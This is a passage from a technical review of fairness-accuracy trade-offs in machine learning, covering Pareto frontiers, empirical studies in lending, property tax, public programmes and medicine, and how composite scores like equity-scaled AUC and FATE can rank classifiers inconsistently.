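where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive and γ_f is zero or more. With all three weights equal, this is the Rawlsian's ranking.

The shape of the frontier depends on what information the inputs provide about each group. Each group has a best algorithm, the one that gives it the lowest error rate. The inputs are group-balanced if, under each group's best algorithm, that group's error rate is no higher than the other's. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error rate under both algorithms. In the following invented example, each cell gives group 1's error rate and then group 2's.

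| | Best for group 1 | Best for group 2 | A third algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced inputs | 10%, 25% | 20%, 15% | 22%, 22% |
| Skewed inputs | 10%, 25% | 12%, 20% | 24%, 26% |

With balanced inputs, moving from group 1's best algorithm towards group 2's lowers group 2's error rate and raises group 1's, and the two rates are equal at some point in between. Using the first algorithm for a random quarter of people and the second for the rest gives both groups an error rate of 17.5%. Even somebody who cares only about equality therefore has no reason to choose the third algorithm, which equalises the error rates at 22%.

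With skewed inputs, group 2's error rate cannot fall below 20%, where it is still 8 points above group 1's. To narrow the gap further, the developer has to make group 1 worse off, and a single algorithm for everyone may then do worse for group 2 as well. The third algorithm raises both error rates and cuts the gap to 2 points. Someone with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 would prefer it to group 2's best algorithm if their γ_f is above 3.

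The theorem generalises this example. With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one group's best point to the other's, and the only choice is whose accuracy to favour. With skewed inputs, it continues past the disadvantaged group's best point, along a stretch where both error rates rise as the gap closes, unless that point already has the smallest attainable gap. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026 contains the same result, and in it Liang and colleagues write that making predictions worse for everyone to narrow the gap is "justified if and only if inputs are group skewed". "Justified" means only that someone with preferences of the permitted kind would choose it. Whether anyone should hold such preferences is a moral question, and many philosophers object to levelling down.

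Inputs are skewed when the same facts predict the outcome for both groups but less reliably for one of them, for instance because hospitals keep fuller records on richer patients. Inputs can be balanced when the groups' outcomes are equally predictable but depend on the facts in different ways, so each group needs its own rule.

Liang and colleagues found both cases in medical data. The first dataset, which Obermeyer and colleagues had already studied, covers 48,784 patients, and the task was to predict who would have more than six chronic illnesses in the following year. The algorithm that was best for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of them and 1.9% of white patients. The algorithm that was best for white patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. White patients had the lower error rate with both algorithms, so the inputs were skewed.

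The second dataset has 101,766 records of people with diabetes, some of whom later returned to hospital. Whether the researchers chose the algorithm to suit women or men, it was wrong for 39% of each sex. The inputs were approximately balanced, and accuracy and fairness barely conflicted.

Some of the skew in the first dataset would probably remain even if the records were equally informative about Black and white patients, because Liang and colleagues count mistakes without regard to type. Serious illness was more common among Black patients, so an algorithm that predicted that nobody would become seriously ill would be wrong about roughly 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients.

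The frontier also depends on whether the developer may use a different algorithm for each group. In the skewed example, separate algorithms would give group 1 an error rate of 10% and group 2 one of 20% at the same time. The developer could then close the gap by raising group 1's error rate to 20% without changing group 2's. With a single algorithm, both groups had higher error rates, 24% and 26%, which were still unequal. So when a developer tries to equalize error rates, a law against treating the groups differently can lead to more errors for the people it is meant to protect.

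A similar problem arises when a regulator controls the inputs and a firm then picks the most accurate algorithm. Suppose that without a certain test both groups have an error rate of 50%, and that the test is always right for group 1 but right only 60% of the time for group 2. A firm with access to the test has error rates of 0% and 40%. A strict egalitarian would ban the test and keep both groups at 50%. If the regulator can treat the groups differently, it can instead add noise to group 1's results until both error rates are 40%, which is better for both groups than a ban. Liang and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that when group identity is available, banning another useful input makes every regulator with the kind of preferences they study worse off.

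### When the best rule favours weaker candidates

When fairness is defined by selection rates, the best decision rule always accepts the most promising applicants within each group. Suppose a lender refuses someone with a 70% chance of repaying and accepts someone from the same group with a 60% chance. Swapping the two decisions raises the lender's expected profit without changing the group's selection rate. The lender can repeat such swaps until it accepts everyone in the group above a single cut-off.

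Wilms and Heitz extend this argument to the utility matrices of the first section. They prove that any rule without a single cut-off per group can be replaced by one that gives the decision maker more utility and keeps the average utility of each group's members the same. Every rule on the frontier therefore has one cut-off per group, although the decision maker sometimes selects the people below it and rejects those above it.

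This can happen with utilities that look reasonable. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves sick people and has severe side effects for healthy ones, worth +1 and −1 to the patient. Suppose the clinic counts +1 for treating a sick patient and −0.5 for treating a healthy one, and has these invented patients:

| | Patients | Chance of being sick | Clinic's expected gain per treatment | Patient's expected gain |
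|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Group 1 | 40 | 40% | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| Group 2 | 100 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

The clinic's utility is highest, at 80, if it treats everyone. The average member of group 1 then gains 0.4 and the average member of group 2 gains nothing. No decision rule can change group 2's average, so the clinic can equalise the averages only by bringing group 1's down to zero. One way is to treat nobody in group 1, which reduces the clinic's utility to 25. Its utility is higher, at 37.5, if it treats all 40 patients it expects to harm and only 10 of the 60 who are probably sick, so that the losses of the 40 cancel the gains of the 10. This rule is an upper cut-off at 90%, with a lottery among the patients exactly on it.

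No decent clinic would do this, and the problem is the fairness score, which rewards equalising the groups. If the clinic instead tried to do as much as possible for the worse-off group, treating everyone would be best on both objectives, because group 2's average is zero whatever the clinic does. The frontier would then be a single point. With the same patients and utilities, equalising the groups reduces the clinic's utility by more than half, while doing the most for the worse-off group doesn't reduce it at all.

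Upper cut-offs can appear when selection would benefit some people in a group and harm others, as in the clinic, where the dividing line is a 50% chance of being sick. They cannot appear when fairness is measured by selection rates, because every selection then counts as equally good for the person selected. They can also appear under predictive parity, as in Favier and Calders' example of the college that admits women it expects to drop out. Wilms and Heitz tested four million pairs of cut-offs on an artificial population, using the clinic's utilities. Lower cut-offs were best for both groups when the gap in average utility was above 0.18. Below that, the best rule had an upper cut-off for one of the groups. Earlier methods that considered only lower cut-offs would have missed this part of the frontier.

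### One form of rule and many frontiers

The best rule keeps the same form across applications. The theorem of Wilms and Heitz holds for any population, any sensible utility for the decision maker, and any single fairness score that depends on the groups' average utilities. It does not cover criteria that combine two scores, such as equalised odds. The developer's training method does not affect where the frontier lies.

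An algorithm can even approximate group-specific cut-offs without access to anyone's group. Wilms and Heitz examined a method by Liu and Vicente on the same kind of census data that Zhao and Gordon used. The method's inputs did not include the protected attribute, but when it had to keep the selection gap down to 5 points, it in effect used a lower cut-off for one group than for the other. People's other details were enough to tell the groups roughly apart, as with the applicant with the 58% cut-off. However, the method's cut-offs were blurred, so it was less accurate than a pair of sharp ones, even at its most accurate setting, where both groups should have the same cut-off and knowing the group doesn't help. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a law that treats group-specific cut-offs as discrimination should treat such an algorithm the same way.

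The location of the frontier does not carry over from one application to another. Computing it requires knowing how many people in each group have each probability of being qualified, along with the utilities and the fairness score. Estimating those numbers from a limited sample is a separate problem. Two banks with different records would share a frontier if their applicants had the same spread of probabilities, but there is no reason to expect a bank and a hospital to have the same spread. Liang and colleagues show that the frontier also becomes longer if unfairness is measured by the ratio of the groups' error rates instead of the difference, since people who care about ratios would choose some points that nobody who cares about differences would.

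These results count against both the claim that accuracy and fairness always conflict and the claim that they never do. They leave open whether a universal exchange rate between the two is right, but such a rate would not produce the same compromise everywhere. Among the 200 loan applicants, closing the selection gap by one point lowers accuracy by 0.5 points for the lender who knows exactly who will repay, and by 0.1 points for the lender who knows only their chances of repaying. An evaluator who set the exchange rate λ at 0.3 for everyone would advise the first lender to leave the gap open and the second to close it.

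## What has been measured in different applications

No real lender or public agency knows people's exact chances, so researchers estimate the trade-off by building and comparing models. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, by Evelyn Smith, Emma Harvey and three colleagues, does this for the US property tax, using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties.

A county assessor estimates what each home would sell for, and the owner pays tax in proportion to the estimate. Most assessors know much less about a home than its buyer does, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. This overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Economists call such a tax regressive. By one measure, 98% of counties had regressive assessments.

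Smith and colleagues define fairness as the absence of this pattern, and accuracy as a small average percentage error against the sale price. They ran two experiments, training models on past sales in each county and testing them on the most recent year. The first compared a simple model that used three features of each property with one that used up to 12 more. The second started from the county's actual assessments and added free Census data about the neighbourhood, such as income and education. They left the 17 states that cap increases in assessments out of the second experiment.

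| Added information | Counties tested | Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly | Both improved | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More property features | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

The nine counties with a trade-off include Queens in New York and King County in Washington, which contains Seattle. Smith and colleagues found nothing that distinguished these nine from the other counties and suspect that some of the small trade-offs are noise.

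The success rates of 99.9% and 96% cover only the counties where both measures changed significantly. In the other 1,151 and 1,381 counties, at least one measure did not clearly change, so small trade-offs could have gone unnoticed. Adding free Census data improved both measures in about one county in seven, which is still a large benefit. On average, adding the data would also lower assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black.

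### Why accuracy and fairness improved together

For one pair of measures, Smith and colleagues derive an exact link between fairness and accuracy. Let β be the slope of log(assessment ÷ sale price) against log(sale price). A β of zero means a proportional tax, and a negative β means a regressive one. For two models, A and B, with the same average prediction, their proof implies

β_B − β_A = [(Var_B − Var_A) − (MSE_B − MSE_A)] / (2 × Var_S)

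Var_A and Var_B are the variances of the models' predicted log prices, MSE is the mean squared error of those predictions, and Var_S is the variance of the actual log prices. The published formula also has a bias term, with its sign reversed, but this term vanishes when the average predictions are equal. A model therefore becomes fairer if its errors shrink or its estimates vary more. It can become more accurate but less fair if it reduces its errors by making its estimates vary less.

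An invented county in which Var_S is 0.25 shows both possibilities:

| Model | Variance of predictions | Mean squared error | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few features | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.4 |
| More features | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| More features, estimates spread out by a quarter | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0 |

With a β of −0.4, a home worth twice as much as another is assessed at a 24% smaller share of its price. With a β of −0.2, the difference is 13%. The second model is more accurate and fairer than the first because its extra features help the assessor tell cheap homes from expensive ones. The Census data did this by lowering estimates for cheaper homes and raising them for more expensive ones. The second model is also more accurate than the third but, unlike the third, it makes the tax regressive.

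Assessment appeals can cause the same conflict. Owners can ask the county to lower an assessment they think is too high, and owners of expensive homes do so more often. In Cook County, Illinois, between 2021 and 2023, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. Successful appeals raise average accuracy by correcting real mistakes, but they mostly cut taxes for owners of expensive homes, while cheap homes keep their inflated assessments. So even within property taxation, whether accuracy and fairness conflict depends on how the county improves accuracy.

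The choice of fairness measure also helps to explain the favourable results. Perfectly accurate assessments would be completely fair by this measure, even though perfectly accurate predictions can violate demographic parity. Smith and colleagues name the measure as one of the main differences between their study and those that found a conflict. Comparing property tax with lending therefore also means comparing two fairness measures. The study also treats a home's sale price as its true value, although homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for as much as 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere.

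### Four public programmes with limited places

Smith and colleagues changed the information given to the models. A stricter test for a trade-off keeps that information fixed and imposes a fairness requirement. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports such a test for four programmes, each of which could help only a limited number of people, buildings or projects.

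| Programme | Places | Base rate | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | 12% | Race | 0.84 |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income | 0.47 |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to school grade | 0.71 |
| Help for school crowdfunding projects, US | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty | 0.83 |

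The researchers trained a wide range of models for each programme and judged them by precision, the share of selected cases that turned out to need help. The best models were a strong baseline, with about twice the precision of random selection in three programmes and more than four times in the jail programme. But the models missed a much larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In the jail programme, the true positive rate, the share of people in need whom the models selected, was 40–100% higher for white people than for Black people.

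Rodolfa and colleagues then set a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates would match. They chose the cut-offs using earlier data and tested them on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme. One point of precision is 5 people on a list of 500, or 100 students on a list of 10,000. Changes this small limit how large any loss of precision could plausibly be, though the high p-values do not prove that there was none.

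The limited number of places helps to explain why improving fairness reduced accuracy so little. If a programme replaces a person whose probability of needing help is p with one whose probability is q, it helps p − q fewer people in need on average. Suppose it reassigns 50 of 500 places, and the people who lose a place were on average 5 percentage points more likely to need help than those who gain one. It then helps an average of 2.5 fewer people in need, which lowers precision by half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that when places are scarce, people in need are common both just above and just below the cut-off. They expect larger losses of accuracy where resources are less limited, or where the model predicts much less well for one group.

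In the jail programme, the result also held for lists of different lengths and when the share of Hispanic people was varied from 5% to 38%. The loss of accuracy was negligible in all four programmes, which deal with jail, housing and schools. This suggests that the type of decision can matter more than the field in which it is made.

### A cost in court and a small one in child welfare

Fairness requirements can make outcomes noticeably worse even when the number of places is limited. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared rules that detain the same number of defendants before trial in Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. A single risk cut-off for everyone prevents the most violent crime. Detaining equal shares of Black and white defendants requires separate cut-offs. They estimated that this would increase violent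 crime by released defendants by 9%, and that equalising the false positive rates would increase it by 7%.

These trade-offs look much larger than those in the four public programmes, partly because of the units. If 10% of released defendants would commit a violent crime, a 9% relative increase raises that to 10.9%, a change of less than 1 percentage point. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might call that negligible, but it would matter to the additional victims. The estimate depends on recorded crime, which may be biased.

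Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, found a smaller loss of accuracy in child welfare. They worked for Oregon's Department of Human Services and built a model to predict whether a child who returns from substitute care to their parents will be back in care within a year, which happens in 17% of cases. A group that included caseworkers, foster parents and former foster youth chose equalised odds as the fairness criterion. In the original model, 34% of Black children whose return would succeed had above-average risk scores, compared with 21% of Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children.

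Purdy and Glass gave each of four racial and ethnic groups its own cut-offs. Their fairness measure takes the pair of groups with the most unequal error rates and divides the lower rate by the higher, so that 1 means parity. The model has three cut-offs, which sort children into four levels of risk:

| Cut-off | Fairness before | Fairness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
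|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.68 | 0.83 | 46% | 45% | 62% | 64% |
| Average risk | 0.61 | 0.82 | 71% | 70% | 27% | 28% |
| High risk | 0.59 | 0.87 | 83% | 83% | 5% | 5% |

In one study, researchers tried 101 weightings of fairness against keeping the original scores. They could reach the greatest fairness by changing fewer than 5% of the scores, so they chose it without having to make a hard compromise.

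Accuracy is a poor measure of the trade-off here, since predicting that every return will succeed would also be right 83% of the time. The rise in the false positive rate at the low-risk cut-off means that, among 1,000 returns, about 17 more children who would do well at home miss out on the lowest risk level. Two other fairness criteria, predictive parity and calibration (how well the scores match the actual risks in each group), also became worse. Purdy and Glass warn that their results may be optimistic, since they chose and tested the cut-offs on the same data.

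### Seventeen methods and a common baseline

Each of these studies leaves readers to decide whether a loss of accuracy is small. Fairea, a method that Hort and colleagues published in 2021, offers a common baseline. It takes the original model's predictions and replaces a random share of them with the majority class, the more common of the two outcomes. Replacing all of them gives everyone the same decision, which removes the gap in selection rates or true positive rates. Replacing a smaller share gives results between those of the original model and full replacement. A method designed to reduce bias should do better than this random replacement, which requires no skill.

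The first section's loan example shows how it works. The original classifier had an accuracy of 82.5% and a true positive gap of 30 points. Rejection is the majority class because 65% of applicants would not repay, so rejecting everyone gives an accuracy of 65% and no gap. Replacing a random two thirds of the classifier's decisions with rejections would on average leave a gap of 10 points and an accuracy of 70.8%. Classifier B had the same gap and an accuracy of 81.5%, so it is a good trade-off under Fairea. A method that reduces the gap but falls below the baseline is a poor trade-off. Otherwise, a method improves both measures (win-win), worsens both (lose-lose), or gains accuracy while increasing bias (inverted).

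*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this baseline to compare 17 methods, counting different settings of the same algorithm separately. It tested them on eight tasks from five public datasets, with seven types of model and 50 runs for each combination. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases. The gap in selection rates narrowed significantly in 59%, but the gap in overall error rates narrowed significantly in only 24%. A quarter of all runs were lose-lose. Reweighing did best by this standard, with 27% of its runs win-win and another 50% good trade-offs, while a version of calibrated equalised odds was lose-lose in 68% of its runs.

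For each task, Chen and colleagues also counted how often each method gave the best trade-off across 105 combinations of model and measures. Methods can tie, so several can score highly on the same task.

| Task and protected attribute | Most frequent winner | Its share of wins | Fairway's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), sex | Prejudice remover and reject option (tied) | 20% | 15% |
| Income (Adult), race | Disparate impact remover | 46% | 9% |
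| Reoffending (COMPAS), sex | Optimized pre-processing | 77% | 20% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | Fairway | 66% | 66% |
| German credit, sex | Meta fair classifier | 63% | 61% |
| German credit, age | Meta fair classifier | 67% | 25% |
| Bank marketing, age | Calibrated equalised odds | 57% | 22% |
| Medical care, race | Reject option | 39% | 18% |

Fairway, which cleans the training data and then optimises for accuracy and fairness together, had the most wins overall, at 30%. Optimized pre-processing clearly won on COMPAS when sex was the protected attribute, but never won on the income or German credit tasks. A method that does well on one dataset could therefore be a poor choice for another, or even for a different protected attribute in the same dataset.

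The results also depended on the model and the measures used. Good trade-offs made up 39% of runs with logistic regression but 27% with random forests. One version of reject option classification, which changes the most uncertain predictions, aims to equalise selection rates. It worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average gap in true and false positive rates in 22.6%.

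Some of the variation between datasets may come from Fairea, because its baseline is harder to beat when one class is much larger. In the bank marketing data, 87.3% of clients did not subscribe to the product, so a model with 90% accuracy loses only 2.7 points by predicting that nobody will subscribe. In the COMPAS data, the majority class is 54.5%, so a model with 68% accuracy loses 13.5 points by making the same prediction for everybody. A method that closes the gap but loses 5 points of accuracy would count as poor on the bank data and good on COMPAS. Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on the bank data and attribute them to the imbalance between the classes, but when accuracy is the measure, the stricter baseline could explain part of the result.

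### Recent curves for familiar datasets

The trade-off also varied between datasets in more recent experiments. According to *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), making models fairer generally reduced their accuracy to some extent on the income, COMPAS, medical and German credit data. How soon accuracy began to fall, and how steeply, depended on the dataset and on how fair an ordinary model already was. The German credit results were erratic, probably because the dataset covers only 1,000 people.

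*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports larger differences. On the income and German credit data, bringing selection rates roughly 50% closer to parity reduced accuracy by about 2%. On COMPAS, the same improvement reduced accuracy by nearly 33%. But a model that makes the same prediction for every COMPAS defendant has no selection gap, and its accuracy is only about a fifth lower than an ordinary model's. If accuracy has its usual meaning here, part of the 33% loss must come from the method, because simpler rules could reach parity with a smaller loss.

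Another experiment on COMPAS, in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), found almost no loss of accuracy. A fairness penalty reduced the equal opportunity gap from 24.2 to 13.0 points, while accuracy went from 68.1% to 67.8%, a change well within the variation between runs. Two older methods in the same comparison lowered accuracy to about 60% and still left gaps of more than 20 points. The two COMPAS experiments used different fairness measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that the size of the trade-off can vary even between experiments that use data from the same county.

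### How far the starting model was from the frontier

A serious objection to findings of no trade-off is that the original model may just have been poor, since a dominated model can improve in both accuracy and fairness whatever the frontier looks like. This could well be true of the property tax. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models, although research has repeatedly found that these outperform other methods. Smith and colleagues raise the objection against their own three-feature models, so they also tested Census data against the counties' actual assessments. They acknowledge that trade-offs might appear once assessors do better.

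The invented county shows how this could happen. An office that starts with few features can gain on both measures by switching to either of the other two models. It must then choose between them, because the second is more accurate and the third is fairer. The same algebra shows that this trade-off doesn't depend on the county's particular numbers. If R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the most accurate model can explain with the available information, that model's β is R² − 1, so the tax is regressive unless prediction is perfect. Bringing β to zero multiplies the mean squared error by 1/R², an increase of 25% when R² is 0.8. By these measures, property tax assessment has a frontier along which accuracy trades off against fairness, and better data moves that frontier.

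The findings are still useful to a county despite this objection. An assessor deciding whether to add Census data needs to know how the data would change current assessments, and in 229 counties both accuracy and fairness would improve. In those counties, adding the data would raise any score that gives positive weight to both. But the findings don't show that assessors can stop weighing accuracy against fairness once they have made the easy improvements.

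The objection applies less to Rodolfa and colleagues, because they searched widely for accurate models before they imposed the fairness requirement. But their models still made many mistakes, and better data could increase or reduce the accuracy lost by requiring fairness in the four programmes, as it did in the previous section's lending example.

Findings of a large loss in accuracy are open to the same kind of doubt, since the method that reduced the disparity may have been poor. The lose-lose runs in Chen and colleagues' comparison are an extreme case, and Liu and Vicente's method, from the previous section, is a milder one. Its curve lies inside the frontier that Wilms and Heitz computed, so anyone who relied on that curve would have overestimated how much accuracy must be given up for fairness. The order of points along a measured curve can also be unreliable. In *Individual Fairness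 via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) study whether similar individuals get similar predictions. They found that a stronger fairness penalty did not always make a model fairer, so they treat their results as a set of options rather than an ordered path.

A fair comparison between applications would keep each one's data fixed, search hard for the most accurate model, and then impose the same fairness criterion everywhere, using a method known to come close to the best achievable trade-off. Rodolfa and colleagues came nearest to this, but all four programmes they studied offered help to a limited number of people. We can't assume that fairness would reduce accuracy as little for a lender free to approve any number of loans, or for a court deciding whom to detain.

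## What fixed composite scores do to the ranking of classifiers

Researchers who rank models by a composite score rarely state its exchange rate, meaning how much utility must rise to keep the score unchanged when disparity rises slightly. Anyone can calculate this rate from the formula. For several scores in current use, it depends on things that have little to do with the application, such as how many groups the researchers compare or how uneven their baseline model was.

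### Three versions of equity-scaled AUC

Many medical classifiers give each patient a risk score, and the hospital chooses the cut-off. Researchers usually judge these classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with the disease, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A group's AUC compares only patients within that group.

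Equity-scaled AUC lowers this figure when it differs between groups:

equity-scaled AUC = overall AUC / (1 + D)

Papers define D differently. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 medical imaging models, uses the standard deviation of the groups' AUCs. *Fair-MoE* (2025) and *FairEnc* (2026) add up the distances between each group's AUC and the overall AUC, while *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) averages them. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) prints the formula with a minus sign before D, which would raise the score of a model that performs less evenly across groups, but this is probably a misprint.

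The choice can decide which model wins. Take two invented models, P and Q:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| AUC in group 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| AUC in group 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Score with the standard deviation | **0.857** | 0.851 |
| Score with the summed distances | 0.818 | **0.843** |

Averaging the distances gives the same scores here as the standard deviation. But the standard deviation has two formulas. The table uses the one that divides by the number of groups, while some software defaults to the one that divides by one less than that number. The second formula gives P a score of 0.841 and Q a score of 0.848, so Q wins. Two teams could use the same published scoring formula on the same models and disagree about the winner because of a software setting.

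The ranking reverses because the two measures of D give different weight to the gap between the groups. If D rises slightly, AUC must rise by AUC/(1 + D) times as much to keep the score the same, so one point of D is worth a little less than one point of AUC. For P and Q, the summed distances equal the whole gap, while the standard deviation equals half of it. Starting from P, narrowing the gap by one point is therefore worth 0.82 points of AUC with the summed distances and 0.43 with the standard deviation.

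The summed version also puts more weight on fairness as the number of groups grows. Suppose P's developers split the same patients by sex, age and race into eight groups, four with an AUC of 0.95 and four with 0.85. The standard deviation is still 0.05, but the distances add up to 0.40, and the score falls from 0.818 to 0.643. *Fair-MoE* presents the score as a test of whether gains in fairness reach an "acceptable balance" with performance. With this formula, whether a balance counts as acceptable depends on how finely researchers divide the patients. Masroor and colleagues average the distances when they score diagnosis but sum them in the corresponding score for outlining parts of an image, so they weigh disparity more heavily in the second task without giving a reason.

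Their own results contain a reversal. They trained a model to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, then fine-tuned a copy for women. The copy had a higher AUC for both sexes. The last two rows apply the other two formulas to their figures.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.9300 | 0.9420 |
| AUC for women | 0.9276 | 0.9585 |
| AUC for men | 0.9287 | 0.9300 |
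| Score with averaged distances | 0.9283 | **0.9288** |
| Score with the standard deviation | **0.9295** | 0.9288 |
| Score with the summed distances | **0.9266** | 0.9159 |

The gain for men is small enough to be noise, but women gain 3 points. Two of the three formulas still rank the original model first, and the third puts the better model ahead by only 0.0005.

The AUC gap in these scores also has hidden weights. According to *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026), a group's AUC is one half plus an average, over all cut-offs, of the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Cut-offs count for more where that group has more scores, so the AUCs of two groups weight the cut-offs differently. Suppose a model sorts patients into high, medium and low risk. In group 1, half of the sick patients are rated high risk and everyone else is rated low risk. In group 2, all the sick patients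 and half of the healthy ones are rated medium risk, and the rest are rated low risk. Both groups have an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half. But a hospital that treats only high-risk patients will treat half of the sick people in group 1 and none in group 2. *One Curve, Different Weights* recommends weighting the cut-offs identically for both groups, and suggests the cut-off that the decision maker uses as the natural choice.

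### Levelling down

Q ranks above P on the summed distances, although group 1's AUC is 8 points lower under Q and group 2's is the same. A developer could therefore raise P's score by levelling down, that is, by making P worse for group 1.

Whether lowering the better-off group's AUC raises the score depends on the formula and the sizes of the groups. Suppose, as an approximation, that overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by size. Lowering the better-off group's AUC by one point then narrows the gap by one point and lowers overall AUC by that group's share of patients. If the formula uses the summed distances, this raises the score whenever the score is already greater than that share. Almost any useful model meets this condition when the groups are equal in size. If the formula uses the standard deviation, the score has to be more than twice the share, which is impossible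 for equal groups but easy when the better-off group is small. For example, if group 1 makes up 30% of patients and the AUCs are 0.95 and 0.85, the standard deviation formula gives a score of 0.838. Cutting group 1's AUC to 0.85 raises the score to 0.850.

A linear score can do the same, even if its weight reflects the real harm of each type of error. In the second section's cancer screening example, a missed cancer counted as 20 false alarms, which gave the true positive gap a weight of 0.95 in the choice between classifiers A and B. A third classifier, C, is identical to A except that it misses 20 more people in group 1.

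| | Missed in group 1 | Missed in group 2 | False alarms | Accuracy − 0.95 × gap | Harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 160 | 0.71 | 960 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 235 | 0.82 | 735 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 160 | **0.89** | 1,360 |

C has the highest score but does the most harm. The weight of 0.95 was right for choosing between A and B because both missed the same number of people in group 1, so the gap could narrow only if the clinic found more cancers in group 2. A clinic that applied the same weight to a longer list of classifiers would choose the worst one. A fixed weight can therefore mislead even within the application it was chosen for.

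Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is widespread because researchers define fairness as a small gap between groups and seldom ask how the gap became small. They allow that levelling down could sometimes be right, but find that researchers rarely measure or report what they would need to justify it. They propose minimum standards for every group instead, such as a lowest acceptable true positive rate, which a developer can meet only by serving the worst-off group better.

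One egalitarian reply comes from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who holds that equality can make an outcome better in one respect without making it better overall. This is a reason to give the gap some weight, but not enough for Q to beat P. Another reply is that one group's advantage can harm the other when they compete for the same thing. If a hospital has 100 places in a treatment programme and fills them by risk score, finding more of the sick people in group 1 may push out sick people in group 2. Group 2 could then be better off under Q, even though its own AUC is the same. This reply does not apply to a scan that takes nothing away from other patients. A regulator might also refuse to approve P to get its developer to collect better data about group 2, but that would be a reason to delay P, not to install Q.

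These replies depend on facts about the application, such as whether places are limited. A formula that contains only AUCs cannot take these facts into account.

### Relative changes and the FATE score

Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024), in *FairREAD*, compared methods for reducing disparities in chest X-ray diagnosis. One of their summary measures is FATE, a score from an earlier paper by Xu and colleagues, which adds up relative changes from an ordinary baseline model:

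FATE = (AUC − AUC₀)/AUC₀ − (gap − gap₀)/gap₀

AUC₀ and gap₀ are the baseline's AUC and gap. (The published formula has a different disparity measure in one place, apparently by mistake.) The exchange rate is AUC₀/gap₀, so it rises as the baseline's gap shrinks. With a baseline AUC of 0.90 and a gap of 0.20, narrowing the gap by 0.01 is worth 0.045 of AUC. If the baseline's gap is 0.02, the same change is worth 0.45, which is more than the 0.40 separating that baseline from random guessing. If the baseline has no gap, the formula divides by zero.

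The same thing happens, less dramatically, with the four diagnoses in the study:

| Diagnosis | Baseline AUC | Baseline gap | AUC worth giving up to narrow the gap by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.888 | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.853 | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Pneumonia | 0.778 | 0.096 | 0.08 |
| Fracture | 0.757 | 0.164 | 0.05 |

A point of disparity counts four times as much for pleural effusion, where the gap between groups was smallest, as for fractures, where it was largest. Nothing about the four diseases supports the rates in the table. Halving a gap of 0.20 improves the ranking of far more patients than halving a gap of 0.02, so anyone who defends the rates by valuing the two equally needs to argue for that.

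The high rate for pleural effusion affects the ranking there. FCRO had an AUC of 0.880 and a gap of 0.040, while FairAdaBN had an AUC of 0.896 and a gap of 0.048. FCRO ranks higher on FATE, with a score of 0.149 against 0.006. Anyone who thinks a point of the gap is worth less than two points of AUC would reverse that order. Under equity-scaled AUC for two groups, a point of the gap is always worth less than one point of AUC, so FairAdaBN ranks higher.

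Small gaps also make FATE unreliable. Across the five training runs for pleural effusion, the gap's standard deviation was 0.004 for the baseline and 0.009 for FairAdaBN. A change of 0.004 in a method's gap moves its FATE by about 0.09, and a change of 0.009 moves it by about 0.19. The six methods' AUCs range from 0.866 to 0.901, and that whole range moves FATE by only 0.04. For this diagnosis, noise in the gap can therefore affect FATE more than any difference in how well the methods detect the disease.

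### A model that no weighted sum selects

Using weights also creates a problem that better weights cannot solve. Consider three models, with fairness measured as 1 minus the gap:

| | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.78 |
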